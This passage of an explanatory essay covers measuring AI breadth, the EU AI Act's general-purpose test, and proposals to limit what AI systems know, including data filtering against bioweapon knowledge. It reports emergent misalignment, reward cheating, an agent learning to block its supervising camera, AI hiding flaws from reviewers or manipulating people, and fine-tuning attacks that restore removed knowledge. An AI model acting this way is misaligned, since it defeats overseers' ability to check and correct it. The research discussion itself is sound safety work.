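Developers can add an incentive to stay narrow, which training otherwise lacks, by penalising a model for departing from its original answers in other domains. Zhao and colleagues used such a penalty to cut cheating on training rewards from 42–55% to at most 0.2%, and the models still gained accuracy. The penalty can also block harmless learning. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) tested several training methods and found that models under such a penalty learned algebra with the usual symbol meanings but couldn't learn any of the exercise's three higher tiers. Paulo and colleagues cite a comparison in which no method perfectly preserved the narrow behaviour while preventing the broad one.

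Stopping training sooner is simpler. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, with no significant misalignment yet. Across the seven runs that ended in misalignment, stopping at the last safe copy kept 93% of the task performance on average, though only 75% in the worst case. They therefore describe the misalignment as an avoidable result of overtraining, although it was harder to separate from the task when they trained on medical advice. Misalignment is also fairly easy to reverse once someone has noticed it. OpenAI brought a model trained on insecure code back to 0% misalignment with 120 examples of secure code.

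Both remedies require the developer to test the model well outside its intended domain. Reading the training examples isn't a reliable substitute. Paulo and colleagues used a set of bad career advice that produced misaligned answers 45% of the time. Removing the 20% of examples they estimated to be most influential lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. The most influential examples also differed between models. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) found that training on examples that were all appropriate in their own domain raised the rate of misaligned answers on gender equality from at most 3.4% to between 29% and 51%, because the models applied what they had learned in a setting where it was wrong.

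None of this is a reason to worry about chess engines, because an engine trained only on chess has no other abilities for unwanted behavior to spread to. The same is broadly true of AlphaFold. The problem arises when a developer tries to turn a general model into a specialist. A product sold as a legal or medical specialist may have been built either way, and a buyer relying on its narrowness needs to know which.

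## Can the breadth of a system's competence be measured?

A buyer who can't find out how a specialist product was built could instead test it on tasks from many domains. The share of tasks it completes isn't enough to measure its breadth, because two systems with the same average score can differ completely in how broad they are.

Suppose a tester has 100 tasks, one for each combination of ten domains and ten levels of difficulty. System A solves the five easiest tasks in every domain, while System B solves every task in five domains and none in the other five, so both score 50%.

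If we count the domains in which each system passes, which one is broader depends on the pass mark. If the pass mark is 50%, A passes in ten domains and B in five, so A is broader. If it is 60%, A passes in none and B still passes in five. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to grade agents, describes two five-level scales of generality that face this problem. One is based on a minimum level of performance across tasks. The other is Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's, whose fourth level requires success in a majority of human cognitive domains. Applying that level requires deciding what counts as success and how many domains there are, which is as disputable as it was for chemistry.

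### How sharply success falls with difficulty

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, proposed a measure that needs no list of domains. They call a system fully general if it solves every task up to some level of difficulty, however low that level is. The calculation has four steps:

1. Give each task a difficulty, *h*.
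2. For each difficulty, find the share of tasks that the system solves, ψ(*h*).
3. Plot ψ against *h*. The area under the curve, Ψ = ∫ψ(*h*) d*h*, is the system's *capability*.
4. Calculate the *spread*, *S* = √(2∫*h*ψ(*h*) d*h* − Ψ²). *Generality* is 1/*S*.

The integral in the last step is larger when the successes are on harder tasks. For a given capability, it is smallest when the system solves all the easiest tasks and no others, and the spread is then zero. On a continuous difficulty scale from 0 to 10, A's curve stays at 1 up to difficulty 5 and then drops to 0, while B's is flat at 0.5.

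| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, Ψ | 5 | 5 |
| ∫*h*ψ(*h*) d*h* | 12.5 | 25 |
| Spread, *S* | √(25 − 25) = 0 | √(50 − 25) = 5 |
| Generality, 1/*S* | Infinite | 0.2 |

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found real systems like B when they compared 48 people and 12 computer systems on filling in missing letters in a series. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved some hard series that followed such progressions but failed on easy series that followed a different pattern.

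A very weak system can also count as perfectly general. One that solves only the easiest level in each domain has a spread of zero, just as A does. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) had already made this point about an earlier version of the metric, which gave infinite generality both to an agent perfect up to difficulty 5 and to one perfect up to difficulty 2. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues accept this result because they want to allow for a general system that isn't very intelligent, such as an assistant that can do a wide range of things but only simple ones. They report capability separately.

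A bigger problem for anyone who wants to certify a system as narrow is that the metric can't distinguish specialists from systems that fail at random. A system that solves a random half of the tasks at every difficulty has the same flat curve as B, and so the same generality. The metric also fails to rank specialists by how many domains they cover. A system that solves everything in one domain and nothing elsewhere has a flat curve at 0.1 and a spread of 3, so its generality is 0.33, which is higher than B's, although B covers five domains. A normalised version, which runs from −1 to +1, removes this false ranking but gives 0 to every system with a flat curve, whether it covers one domain or nine. A regulator could learn from the metric that a system's failures don't depend on difficulty, but would have to look at the domains to learn why.

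A highly general system is predictable in one respect, because anyone who knows how hard a task is can tell whether the system will solve it. This is the kind of predictability that concerns Hernández-Orallo and colleagues. Aguirre treats predictability as characteristic of narrow systems, but the two views are compatible because he is concerned with predicting what kinds of task a system can do.

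### Chollet's measure of learning

The AI researcher François Chollet objected to grading systems by skill alone, because a developer can produce skill at a task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In simplified form, a system that reaches a given level of skill at a task earns credit in proportion to

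generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

and its intelligence is the average credit over a stated range of tasks, called its scope. *Generalisation difficulty* is roughly how far the task departs from what the system has already met. If every test question appeared in training, it is zero, and so is the credit. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 10 games and the other after 10,000. The first earns far more credit. A chess engine that learned from millions of games earns little for its skill, even though no person can beat it.

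Nobody can compute this measure directly. Chollet's formal definition uses algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in something by the length of the shortest program that produces it. To prove that a program is the shortest, we would have to rule out every shorter one, including those that are still running and may never finish. No general procedure can determine whether any given program will finish. Language models also pose a practical problem, because outsiders rarely know exactly what was in their training data.

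Researchers have therefore used substitutes. Chollet used a set of visual puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, each designed to be solvable with very basic knowledge and a few examples. *Towards A Measure Of General Machine Intelligence* (2021) had systems write their solutions as diagrams of linked steps, then measured how far the best diagram for a new task was from the nearest one in training. This distance can be computed, but only for tasks that people can express in such diagrams, like running a web search or playing a YouTube video. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) observes that the terms in Chollet's definition can be quantified in several ways, so two testers who accept it might still rank systems differently. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence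 can be reduced to efficient learning.

Chollet's measure rates how efficiently a system learns new skills, so even a perfect version would not measure domain breadth. A system that became competent in medicine, law and chemistry through enormous amounts of practice is broad, even if it scores low on his measure. The measure matters more for systems that keep learning after release, because one that picks up new skills quickly may not stay narrow.

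### Ten abilities with equal weights

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI whose mental abilities are at least as varied and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores systems on ten abilities drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed by studying which mental tests people tend to do well or badly on together. Each ability contributes up to 10% of the total score, and 100% signifies AGI.

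| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving knowledge, without making things up | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed on simple tasks | 3% | 3% |
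| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Nobody seems to have published scores for 2026 models, perhaps partly because Hendrycks and colleagues released task descriptions rather than a ready-made test, so someone has to assess each new model by hand. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still takes its figures from this table.

The total has the same weakness as the 50% that A and B share. A system that is perfect at five abilities and scores zero on the other five gets 50%, and so does one that is half-competent at all ten. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, gives the example of an AI that scores 90% on speed and nothing on storing memories. Its speed still adds nine points to the total, though he doubts that a system unable to retain anything new could count as generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an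 alternative to the plain average. One simple alternative is the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. It goes to the opposite extreme, because GPT-5's single zero would reduce its total to zero.

Reynolds also points out that current models use very long inputs or outside storage to "fake persistence". That may well be cheating in a test of the model's intelligence. A regulator has less reason to care, because a scaffold that saves notes to a file lets the whole system carry information from one week to the next. A memory score of zero therefore describes the model and could mislead a regulator about the product.

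*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that taking the ten abilities from an existing theory helps because nobody can drop the inconvenient ones after seeing a system's results without announcing the change. But it notes that the score measures how many abilities a system covers and doesn't require the system to transfer them to unfamiliar conditions.

The main problem with using the test to judge narrowness is that it measures abilities rather than domains. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out the specialised knowledge that people are paid for. A chess engine would presumably score close to zero, which seems right. But a program that could only break into computers might also score close to zero, and a model that could plan the synthesis of a nerve agent would score no higher for it than a model with good general chemistry. Because the test estimates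 how far a system is from a human-like mind, a low score is poor evidence that the system has no dangerous speciality.

### Does one general factor explain the scores?

Ten separate scores would be unnecessary if they all rose and fell together, as people's scores partly do. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test usually did well on others, and attributed this to a general factor, *g*. If AI systems have a similar factor, it might be hard to build a system that is strong in only one area.

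The published scores fit this idea only loosely. GPT-5 beat GPT-4 on seven of the ten abilities and equalled it on the other three, while its reasoning score rose from 0% to 7%. Two models are also far too few to establish a factor. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, at least ten systems for each test, which would mean at least 100 models for these ten scores.

Recent papers disagree about how to simplify such scores. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* reduces the ten abilities to two dimensions, but leaves vision and hearing out of both. Its grouping comes from theories of human intelligence, so it is not evidence that AI systems' scores are correlated. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) rejects the search for an underlying "intelligence", arguing that assuming one adds nothing to the observable curve of success against difficulty.

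A factor also depends on which systems are tested, and adding one unusual system can change it. Suppose three models score 20%, 50% and 80% in law, and the same in chemistry. The correlation between the two subjects is 1, so a single factor explains all the variation in their scores. If we add a specialist that scores 100% in law and 0% in chemistry, the correlation falls to −0.02. Likewise, an analysis of a hundred chatbots could find a strong general factor that has no bearing on chess engines, because none were in the sample.

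When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave maze puzzles to 496 people, no single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variation in results, yet some participants were very general by the 2021 metric. They add that a population with a strong general factor (*g*) can still contain a few extreme specialists.

So a strong factor among language models would reflect how developers currently build them. It would suggest that someone who trains a larger general model to get better legal advice should expect the model to improve at chemistry as well. It would not show that strength in one area requires strength in the others, and AlphaFold is a counterexample to any such requirement.

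### The European Union's legal test

European law already depends on a judgement of breadth. The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply *general-purpose AI models* to document them, have a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training data. It defines these models as ones that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition applies however a company puts the model on the market, so a general model still counts as general-purpose when a delivery firm uses it only for parcels.

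The Act doesn't specify how wide a range is wide enough. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply a working test with two parts. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if

- its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and
- it can generate language, as text or speech, or can generate images or video from text.

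The first figure is roughly the number of operations developers use to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token of training text, so a billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens come to about 10²³. The draft had proposed 10²², according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The European Commission raised the figure after deciding that several of its smaller reference models, which universities and non-profits had trained purely for research, did not represent what the Act should cover.

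The Commission singles out language in the second part because models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and because it considers that no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities.

Neither part is final. A model that meets both is still exempt if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a model that meets neither is covered if it turns out to be general. The guidelines illustrate this with examples:

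| What the model does | Training compute | Meets both parts? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generates text, after training on a broad range of it | 10²⁴ | Yes | Probably |
| Generates text, but can't do a wide range of tasks | 10²² | No, too little compute | No |
| Transcribes speech, or reads text aloud | 10²⁴ | Yes | No, if it can do only that |
| Sharpens images, or fills in damaged parts | 10²⁴ | Yes | No, if it can do only that |
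| Generates music with lyrics | 10²⁴ | Yes | No, if it can do only that |
| Generates sound effects and poor-quality speech | 10²⁴ | Yes | No, if it can do only that |
| Plays chess or video games | 10²⁴ | No, wrong kind of output | No |
| Models the weather or physical systems | 10²⁴ | No, wrong kind of output | No |

Seven of these eight models used the same amount of compute, and only one of them is general-purpose. Compute is a poor proxy for breadth because it measures how much work went into training, regardless of subject. A developer can use 10²⁴ operations to train a model on the entire public web or on chess. A fixed compute figure also becomes outdated as methods improve, so a model trained with less than 10²³ operations may eventually do what once took ten times as many.

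The Commission itself calls compute an "imperfect proxy" and uses it for practical reasons. It considered a precise list of the required abilities unworkable because these models vary so much. Compute is a single number that companies can estimate fairly easily, which matters for small firms that only want to know whether the law applies to them. It also requires no testing and is harder to fake than a test result, because large training runs leave invoices and machine logs. A crude measure is acceptable as a first filter, provided that someone examines the exceptions properly. However, the guidelines don't explain how to examine them. They treat transcription as a narrow set of tasks, which is obvious, but give no method for judging a model that handles, say, contracts, tax returns and medical bills.

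The test seems not to have changed in its first year. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but the amendments described in Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* mostly postpone rules on high-risk uses and ban apps that generate intimate images of people without their consent. (Mondaq dates the guidelines on general-purpose models to 18 July 2026, but this looks like a misprint, since the Commission published them on that day in 2025.) Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and governments had pressed the Commission to update a compute threshold from 2023, but that it had not committed to doing so. This is apparently the separate threshold of 10²⁵ operations, above which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks and adds further duties. The Commission has said it may later consider benchmarks when deciding which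 models are general-purpose.

In the meantime, its *General FAQ* describes the test as "not an absolute rule", and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act. But a company that wrongly claims to be exempt now risks penalties. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine suppliers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

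An exempt model is not necessarily a tool. The chess model would be exempt whether it displayed its moves or played them, and a model that ran a power station by itself could be exempt on the same grounds, though other parts of the Act might apply to it.

### Tasks, weights and difficulty

Anyone who measures breadth has to choose the tasks. *On the Measure of a Model* warns that an average which ignores difficulty changes arbitrarily with the sample. If our tester adds 100 easy tasks from the first five levels, spread evenly over the ten domains, System A's average rises from 50% to 75% and B's stays at 50%. When the tasks are grouped by difficulty, A's capability remains 5. But if the 100 new tasks come from B's five domains, spread evenly over the ten levels, B's average rises to 75% and its capability rises from 5 to 7.5. Grouping by difficulty doesn't correct for too many tasks from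 some domains, so the tester still needs some view of what the domains are.

The weights given to different abilities can matter as much. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) bases a generality score on the same theory of human abilities as Hendrycks and colleagues, but gives half the weight to sensing and movement, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities. A chatbot with full marks for every kind of reasoning and none for movement would get 50%. Equal weights are no more neutral, because each ability's share of the score depends on how finely someone divides the list. An older version of the theory counts the storage and retrieval of long-term memories as one ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had combined them and weighted the resulting nine abilities equally, GPT-5 would have scored 61%.

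The definition of difficulty is the hardest of these choices to check. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prefer to derive difficulty from the task itself, such as the number of smells that a rat has to remember, while METR uses the time that a skilled person needs. The two measures can differ greatly, since multiplying two 20-digit numbers takes a person several minutes and a calculator almost no time. The definition can also change which system ranks as most general. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied two definitions to the same set of answers from 419 programs that sort irises into three species. When they rated a flower as difficult if the flowers most like it belonged to other species, the most general program was a kind of decision tree. When they rated difficulty by the number of conditions needed to identify the flower, the most general program was a support vector machine.

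A regulator could set the tasks, weights and difficulties and publish them in advance, but companies would then know what to train for. Developers usually want high scores, but one who wants a product to count as narrow wants low scores outside its domain, which are easy to produce. A model trained to refuse every medical question scores zero in medicine, however much medicine it has learned. The examiner would have to try to draw out abilities that the developer denies the model has, and could never be sure of having tried hard enough.

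## Does limiting what a system knows about the world make it a tool?

Proposals to limit world-model scope aim to keep a system from learning about certain subjects, usually people, the system itself, or whoever supervises it. This is different from training a system to refuse questions, because a model that refuses every medical question may still know medicine, and an examiner might be able to elicit that knowledge.

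Limited knowledge can't be what makes a system a tool, because a system that knows very little can still act without human approval. A thermostat has information about only one temperature, and it switches the boiler on by itself. Like advocates of short planning horizons, advocates of limiting a system's knowledge want to protect the person who is supposed to decide. They argue that a system can't plan around someone it has no model of.

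Suppose a program designs bridges and is scored higher for cheaper designs, and an engineer rejects the unsafe ones. To hide a weak joint on purpose, the program would have to predict that someone will read the drawings, what that reader tends to overlook, and how a rejection would affect its score. If its world model covers only steel, concrete, wind and traffic loads, it can't make those predictions. It may still design a weak joint by mistake, but the mistake is no more likely to be in a place the engineer overlooks than anywhere else.

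In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says a system has *strategic awareness* if the models it uses to plan represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the world around it. A chess engine lacks it, however far ahead it plans, because its model contains only the board. A chat assistant can write a competent essay on how generals seize power, so it has much of the relevant knowledge. But Carlsmith's definition also requires a system to plan with that knowledge, which is harder to establish from outside.

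A system can also get around its supervisor through trial and error, without planning. In the grid experiment with MONA, an agent learned to block the camera although it knew nothing about people or what the camera was for. It tried many sequences of moves, and training reinforced the ones that scored well. Leaving people out of a world model therefore protects against deceptions that a system would have to work out in advance, but much less against those it can find by trial and error during training.

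### Proposals to leave people out

In *Epistemic exclusion*, Yudkowsky (2015) described the general idea as an AI that doesn't model some part of physical or mathematical reality, or models it only crudely. If the AI can modify itself, it must also not be motivated to fill the gap, since otherwise it could build the missing model later. He added that nobody had investigated how to do this.

His main example was the *behaviorist genie*. A "genie", in Nick Bostrom's terminology, is an AI that carries out a series of limited tasks for its user. A behaviorist genie may model minds only in ways its designers have approved. For example, it might treat pedestrians as objects that move at walking pace and avoid cars, without representing their beliefs. *Behaviorist genie*, a page on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, gives several reasons for the restriction. The AI would lack the means to manipulate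 its programmers and would find it harder to redesign itself. It also wouldn't simulate a person in so much detail that the simulation might suffer, a danger Bostrom calls *mind crime*. It could still become extremely good with materials and machines.

The designers would need a reliable way to detect every attempt to model a human being or anything people have partly caused, including prices, traffic, dammed rivers and most of what is in a newspaper. Arbital also discusses having staff approve each new subject before the AI may study it, but the AI might start on a new subject involving people every second, which would require 86,400 decisions a day. A commenter on the page doubted that the restriction would help much, arguing that if an AI is more or less under control until it starts thinking about people, something is already deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble in another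 way.

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant consider how to check an AI's work. They imagine an AI that designs a public transport system for a new city. Its owners first test it on invented cities, and the designs look good. This is weaker evidence that the designs are good if the AI has a model of the people who judge them. For illustration, suppose half its designs are good and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones. If the AI models only transport, reviewers might approve 10% of the bad designs, so an approved design has a 90% chance of being good. If the AI has learned what reviewers like and they approve 80% of the bad designs, the chance falls to 53%, even though the reviewers are just as careful. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, so that a high mark is weaker evidence that he knows the subject.

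Kumar and Garrabrant admit that an AI without human models can still fool its reviewers. Engineers who reject a flawed design will alter the AI and try again, and after enough rounds they may keep a version whose flaws they don't notice. This is an outer loop like the one Krueger and colleagues studied. Kumar and Garrabrant expect its effect to be weaker, because engineers make such changes far less often than training adjusts the model.

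They also worry about programming mistakes. If a mistake reverses the sign of the objective, an AI that solves abstract puzzles becomes useless, but one that has learned what people want may start working against what they want. An AI that predicts people accurately also needs little change to manipulate them.

Steven Byrnes proposed leaving the system itself out of its model of the world. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019) describes a program that learns to predict all the data on the internet but has no concept of "me". It could read a news story about an AI project on a supercomputer in Mexico and predict what the project will do next without concluding that it is that project. To find a cure for cancer, its operators would have it search its model for the most likely scenario in which somebody discovers one within ten years. Byrnes argued that such a program would not try to preserve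 itself or manipulate its readers, because it would not know that it exists.

This becomes awkward once the cure has made the program famous, because the news it reads will include many stories about the program itself. If the operators next ask about Alzheimer's disease, the program may predict that the researchers in Mexico will get the answer from their AI, so it has to predict its own answer. To avoid this, Byrnes suggested asking for a cure discovered by people with no access to such an AI.

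One commenter accepted that the program would probably be safe but objected that nobody knows how to build it. A program that affects the world can often predict it better by modeling its own effects, so training for accurate predictions may produce the concept that Byrnes wanted to leave out. Another commenter cited evolution, which has no knowledge of itself but behaves in some ways as if it were preserving itself and acquiring resources. Byrnes corrected some of his examples and replaced the proposal with *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*. He later added a note to the replacement saying that he was no longer excited about this direction.

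Evan Hubinger discusses a more restrictive proposal, STEM AI, in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). The system learns only from abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and its developers inspect its internal workings to make sure that it isn't reasoning about anything else. It could still bring huge benefits by solving problems such as protein folding. But a system that reasons only about technical problems might create another model that reasons about other things. The developers would therefore also have to prevent the system from running its own internal search for ways to achieve an objective, or make sure that any such search is myopic.

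| Proposal | What it leaves out | Who decides whether to act |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviorist genie | Minds, except for approved crude models | The system, within the task it has |
| AI without human models | What people want and how they think | Depends on the design |
| Self-unaware oracle | The system's own existence | The reader |
| STEM AI | Everything except technical problems | Depends on the design |

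Only the self-unaware oracle is clearly a tool, and that is because it does nothing except answer questions.

### Filtering the training data

Developers can keep some subjects out of a language model by deleting text about them before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, with and without a filter. The full filter has two stages:

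1. A program searches each document for terms from a list, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. About 92% of documents contain too few of these terms to matter and go straight into the training data.
2. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled examples, reads the remaining documents and rejects those it rates as hazardous.

The classifier needed less than 1% as much computation as training the model, but the researchers often skipped it because they preferred deleting too much to deleting too little. In the first and longest phase of training, they removed every document that the list caught (8.42% of the total) for both of their main filtered models. In a shorter final phase, they again removed everything the list caught (9.36%) for one model, but used the classifier for the other, which reduced the share removed to 4.96%.

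O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on this set, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version in which the model is given each answer separately, and they compared the probabilities it assigned to them. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

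The researchers compared filtering with *circuit breaking*, which trains a finished model to scramble its own internal activity on chosen subjects. The two methods did about equally well when the testers simply asked questions, but differed when the testers interfered with the models:

| What the tester does | Filtered model | Circuit-broken model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes it on ordinary Wikipedia text | Stays ignorant | Soon answers again |
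| Fine-tunes it on hazardous biology | Resists substantially for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens | Gives way much sooner |
| Puts a passage containing the answer in the prompt | Answers well | Still fails |
| Fine-tunes it and supplies the passage | Answers well | Answers well |

The Wikipedia result is the most informative. Unrelated Wikipedia text can't have taught the circuit-broken model hazardous biology, so the model must have had the knowledge all along. A filtered model, by contrast, has to be taught the subject. The fine-tuning on hazardous biology took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, so the protection is considerable, but an attacker with more money and data could go further. Combining the two defences helped against several attacks, but not against fine-tuning and a supplied passage used together.

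O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology, expecting wrong beliefs to be harder to correct than missing ones. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores. They suspect that the false documents still made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

The researchers used small models and trained them only until the unfiltered one reached 50% on the full public test. The experiment also removed a subject with its own vocabulary, so a list of technical terms could find most documents about dangerous viruses. No list would separate text about people from the rest of the web, because people wrote nearly all of it. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest training in computer-generated virtual worlds instead, which would rule out anything like a present-day language model. Filtering out text about how developers test and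 supervise AI might be more feasible, because there is little of it on the web, but a model trained without that text would still know a great deal about how to mislead people.

### Keeping knowledge in a removable part

Some hazardous documents get past any filter, and a vaccine laboratory that needs the filtered-out knowledge has to use a different model. In 2024 Cloud and colleagues proposed an alternative to filtering called *gradient routing*. The developer sets aside some of a network's parameters for the hazardous subject, and training on documents about that subject adjusts only those parameters. The developer can later set them to zero.

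Shilov and colleagues tested an improved version in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). They removed one language from a small bilingual model and biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. When some training documents were mislabeled, their method was better than filtering at balancing the removal of the target knowledge with the preservation of everything else. Fine-tuning could still restore the biology, but it took seven times as many steps as it did after a standard method for making a finished model forget.

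A developer could in principle keep the removable part for approved customers and delete it for everyone else. This suits a subject like virology, which most users never need. It seems unlikely to work for knowledge of people, because a language model uses that knowledge to continue almost any sentence a person wrote.

### How missing facts come back

Facts are connected, so a system can often work out what its developers removed. Yudkowsky asks how anyone could build an AI that predicts everything in the world except the contents of your basement. Those contents affect your electricity bill, what you buy and how often you go downstairs. An AI that aims to predict all of this accurately would probably develop something that functions as a model of the basement. His other example is a brilliant mathematician who must never find out whether 333 is prime. He might have to forget that a number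 whose digits add up to nine is divisible by nine, and avoid multiplying 3 by 111.

Treutlein and colleagues showed the same thing with a language model in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). They fine-tuned it on documents giving distances between known cities and a city that the documents identified only by a code and did not otherwise describe. The model could then state that the city was Paris and answer other questions about it, without writing out any reasoning. Three accurate distances are enough to fix a point on a map, but the distances were scattered over many documents, and the model had to combine them during training. A filter that checks one document at a time would find nothing to remove. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complicated facts, but as models improve, it should make filtering less dependable.

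People who handle personal data have already run into this problem. One commenter on Byrnes's proposal had worked for a company that sold information about advertising audiences. The company removed identifying details from its records and met the legal standard, but then found that it could still narrow any customer down to about three people.

An excluded subject is easier to recover when it is connected to more of what the system still knows. Arbital suggests that an AI would lose little by having no model of distant alien civilisations, since nothing we can see seems to depend on them. Dangerous virology is connected to the rest of biology but to little outside it, which helps to explain why filtering worked so well. Human beings are connected to most other subjects, so knowledge of them would be much harder to exclude. Yudkowsky allows, however, that an exclusion may only have to be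 good enough for its purpose. For example, a system could know that people buy umbrellas when it rains and still be very bad at lying to them.

A scaffold can also supply excluded knowledge, so that the model doesn't have to infer it. If a filtered model answers well when given a relevant passage, a search tool that finds the passage is enough. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a user with the same search tool could find the information without the model. That is reassuring about someone who wants to build a weapon, though the model might still help him understand what he finds. The reply is less reassuring about strategic awareness, because the concern there is what the system itself can learn. A model that knows nothing about how its developer monitors it may be able to find the developer's published account with one web search.

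O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its model on its own servers could give trusted users access to a database of sensitive facts and withhold it from everyone else. The limits on the system's knowledge would then depend partly on each user's permissions, which are set in the scaffold (the software around the model).

### Work that needs the missing knowledge

Kumar and Garrabrant's own example, an AI that designs a transport system, shows how much less useful an AI becomes when it is denied knowledge of people. It needs to know when people travel, how far they will walk and what they can afford. Even a set of abstract puzzles contains some information about whoever wrote it. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that people could translate useful jobs into precise technical problems that don't mention people, but they admit that nobody knows how to do this for most jobs, and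 that such specifications tend to leave out things we care about.

Preventing a system from learning about people also makes it harder to supervise. Developers often train AI on people's judgements, and some want reviewers to judge the system's reasoning as well as its answers. Those judgements contain information about what the reviewers notice and approve of, so a system that must learn nothing about people can't learn much from them. It could still learn from impersonal feedback, such as the output of a proof checker.

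Hubinger adds that STEM AI has a drawback for everybody, because it could speed up technology, including the technology for building other AI, but could not help make that AI safe. Making AI safe requires thinking about people and what they want. Of the 11 proposals he reviews, only STEM AI has this drawback. Its benefits might give its owners a large enough lead to spend time and money on safety, but they would have to choose to do so.

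### The case for knowing more

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that a system can have a bounded job without having bounded knowledge. His example is machine translation. To translate anything as well as a person does, a system would need to know about sport, chemistry, cultural references and human motives. Google had already trained its translator on tens of millions of sentence pairs, and a version with 278 million parameters handled 12 language pairs. Sentences with the same meaning produced similar internal activity whichever language they came from, which suggests that the system represented meaning to some extent. Yet it only took in text and returned a translation. Its training rewarded only translation, which kept it to that job without anyone having to define translation formally.

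Drexler concedes that how many tasks are like translation is an open question. He also accepts that the same understanding of people would be very dangerous in an autonomous company that only maximised profit. He therefore sees the danger as coming from what a system's training selects for.

Suppose, for example, that an adviser's plan would be worth 10 points to a client, who has an even chance of following it. If the adviser is scored on actual results, its expected score is 5, which it can raise to 9 by overselling the plan until the client is 90% likely to follow it. If it is instead scored on the plan's value *given that the client follows it*, its expected score is 10 whether or not it oversells, so knowing how to manipulate the client does not raise the score. But Drexler warns that competition may still favour the adviser that users find most appealing.

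The translator stays within its job partly because its developers trained it only to translate. A chat assistant with the same breadth of knowledge can translate too, but its training covers thousands of other tasks, so the limits of its job are much less definite.

*Scientist AI* takes Drexler's position further. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two parts. A world model generates theories that might explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. A doctor might ask how likely a drug is to damage the liver, and the system would weigh the theories that fit the evidence instead of relying on only one.

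Scientist AI is nearly the reverse of an epistemic exclusion. It is meant to understand people, deception and power as well as possible, including how a dangerous AI would behave, but have no goals for which to use that understanding. Bengio and colleagues point out that a person can model agents without behaving like them. They would train the system to give the correct probability of each answer given the data, a fixed target that doesn't depend on what happens after it answers. This training problem has only one best solution, so they expect more computing power to make the system both more accurate and safer. To prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, the operators can ask what would happen if the system didn't exist or had no influence, much as with a counterfactual oracle.

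However, the guarantee applies to the exact solution, which a real network only approximates. Bengio and colleagues present a research plan and argue for it without equations. Only experiments can settle whether a large network trained this way would stay free of goals.

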